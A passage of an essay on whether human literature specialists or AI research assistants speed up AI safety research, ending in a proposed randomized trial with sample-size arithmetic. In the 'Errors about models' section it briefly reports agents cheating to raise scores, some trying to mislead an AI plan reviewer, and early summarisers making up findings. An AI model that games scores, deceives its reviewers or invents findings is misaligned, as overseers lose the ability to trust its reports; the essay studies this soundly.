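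The objection applies more to building a general tool than to using one. Capabilities researchers already have Elicit and the chatbots' research modes, so they gain nothing when a safety researcher starts using these tools too. A librarian who works with a safety team, or a well-kept index of alignment forum posts, would mostly help safety research. The 2022 survey describes plans to tailor its tools to alignment and keep most of them private for this reason. However, keeping tools private makes it harder for outsiders to test them and for other safety researchers to use them.

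### Is reading the bottleneck?

Some people surveyed in 2022 doubted that literature tools would help alignment much. One thought that progress might depend more on understanding the half-formed ideas of a few people. A specialist could ask those people about ideas they haven't written down, which an assistant can't summarise.

Experimental work now seems to have enough papers and ideas. Anthropic reports that its staff have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. Wen and colleagues think the main limit on alignment research is shifting to designing evaluations. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, 30 runs that started from human researchers' ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. If literature help only produced more ideas, it would mostly add to the backlog.

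But designing an evaluation takes literature work too. Chen and colleagues' agents had a target only because other researchers had published suitable benchmarks. For each candidate benchmark, the team read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand, and checked that it differed from the benchmarks they already had. A literature specialist could do much of this work, which would help with the stage that Wen and colleagues consider the bottleneck.

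Choosing between ideas is also still partly a human job. Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Part of choosing well is knowing what other people have already tried, and a literature search that rules out a bad experiment saves both computing time and the researcher's time.

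### What researchers may stop learning

Some staff Anthropic surveyed in 2025 feared losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. One said that when producing output is so easy, it gets harder to "take the time to learn something". Others noticed that junior colleagues now took their questions to Claude. If safety researchers get many of their insights from conversation, as the 2022 survey suggests, they could miss ideas by asking Claude instead of each other. But staff also reported learning faster and working confidently in unfamiliar areas. These reports are impressions, mostly about programming, and Anthropic did not measure anyone's skills.

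A researcher who relies on an assistant to read the literature could repeat a paper's conclusion without knowing why the experiment might be wrong. They can avoid much of this problem by delegating the search but reading the most important papers themselves. If an assistant finds 40 papers that each take half an hour to read, reading the five most important takes two and a half hours, compared with 20 hours for all of them. Beginners may need to read more, because they don't yet know enough to tell whether the assistant chose the right five.

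### Errors about models, written by models

Early versions of Elicit sometimes made up findings, even though GPT-3, which wrote the summaries, was given the whole abstract. Ought trained the model further on examples, which made its summaries more relevant but at first made the problem of made-up findings worse. Better training data then reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

In AI safety, the model that writes the summary may also resemble the models that the papers study. If a model tends to play down its own failures, it might play down reports of the same failures in similar models. Nobody seems to have tested this, but one study gives some reason for concern. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 agent runs, and in eight of these the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. These agents were trying to raise a score, but a librarian agent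 has less incentive to lie.

Experiments can catch some errors. If a survey entry describes a training method wrongly, an agent that follows it will probably get a poor score. But there is no such test for a false claim that nobody has tried an experiment, or for a garbled version of a theoretical argument. Al Kalbani and colleagues recommend treating an AI-written synthesis as a list of claims to verify rather than a draft. A second model from another developer could do some of the checking, although two models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

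### The missing trial

The Ottawa trial, in which a computer decided which of a doctor's questions a librarian would answer, could be adapted for safety researchers:

1. Forty-one safety researchers each send in 12 real questions as they come up, such as whether anyone has tried removing the signs of a test from prompts. They note whether they would pursue each question without help.
2. A computer assigns three of each researcher's questions to a specialist, three to an AI research assistant, three to a specialist who uses the assistant, and three to no help. For the last three, the researcher can use ordinary search engines and ask colleagues.
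3. Software records everyone's time, including the time spent writing the request and checking and correcting the answer. The trial reports the researchers' hours and the specialists' hours separately.
4. The researcher finishes each question by writing a short answer with citations, or by dropping it.
5. An editor puts the answers into a common format. At least two experts then grade them for accuracy and missing papers, without knowing what help the researcher had.

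As in Ottawa, everyone has questions in every group. The experts should check specific claims as well as give overall ratings, since the two specialists in the Spanish plume test often disagreed. The organisers could also run the assistant on every question and withhold most of its answers until the end, so they can compare them with the researchers' own.

The trial should report total time, time per good answer and the number of questions dropped, because dropping a question is the quickest way to deal with it. Suppose researchers without help spend 246 hours on 123 questions and produce 60 good answers, or 4.1 hours per good answer. With the assistant they spend 184.5 hours and produce 90, or 2.05 hours each. Total time falls by only 25%, but time per good answer halves.

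The number of questions needed in each group is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

The formula uses the natural logarithm of each time because a few questions will take far longer than the rest, and because a given percentage saving gives the same difference on a log scale for short and long questions.

- z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm. A value of 1.96 means that if the help made no difference, the trial would still report one 5% of the time.
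- z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. A value of 0.84 makes that chance 80%.
- σ is the standard deviation of the log times, which I assume to be 0.8. If a typical question takes two hours, about two thirds of questions would then take between 54 minutes and four and a half hours.
- δ is the smallest difference in log time worth detecting. For a 25% reduction, it is −ln(0.75) ≈ 0.288.

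This gives about 121.4, so each group needs 122 questions. The 41 researchers would supply 123 per group, or 492 altogether.

| Reduction in time | Task speed-up | Questions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 906 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 122 |
| 50% | 2 | 21 |

The value of σ is a guess, so a small pilot should measure it first. If it were 1, each group would need 190 questions. The calculation also covers only one comparison between two groups. Comparing each kind of help with no help, while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, would take about 162 questions per group. Detecting a difference between specialists and assistants could take many more if that difference is small.

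If a question typically takes two hours, the average would be about 2.8 hours, because some would take much longer. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the researchers' time for 492 questions would cost about $200,000, or less if the help saves time. The specialists' pay would be extra.

Recruiting participants could be harder than funding the study. Developers in METR's second experiment held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and safety researchers might likewise hold back questions. Letting them use AI freely for coding and sending them the withheld answers at the end should help.

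The trial would measure task speed-up but not project speed-up. The organisers could ask three months later whether an answer had stopped or changed a project, but such cases would probably be too few to compare the groups reliably. The trial would also miss the papers that an embedded specialist shares unprompted. A short quiz a week after each answer could show whether researchers had understood it, though any loss of judgement might take years to appear. The AI assistant would probably be out of date by the time the results came out. Somebody would also have to repeat the trial with capabilities researchers to learn whether the same help speeds up their work more than it does safety research.
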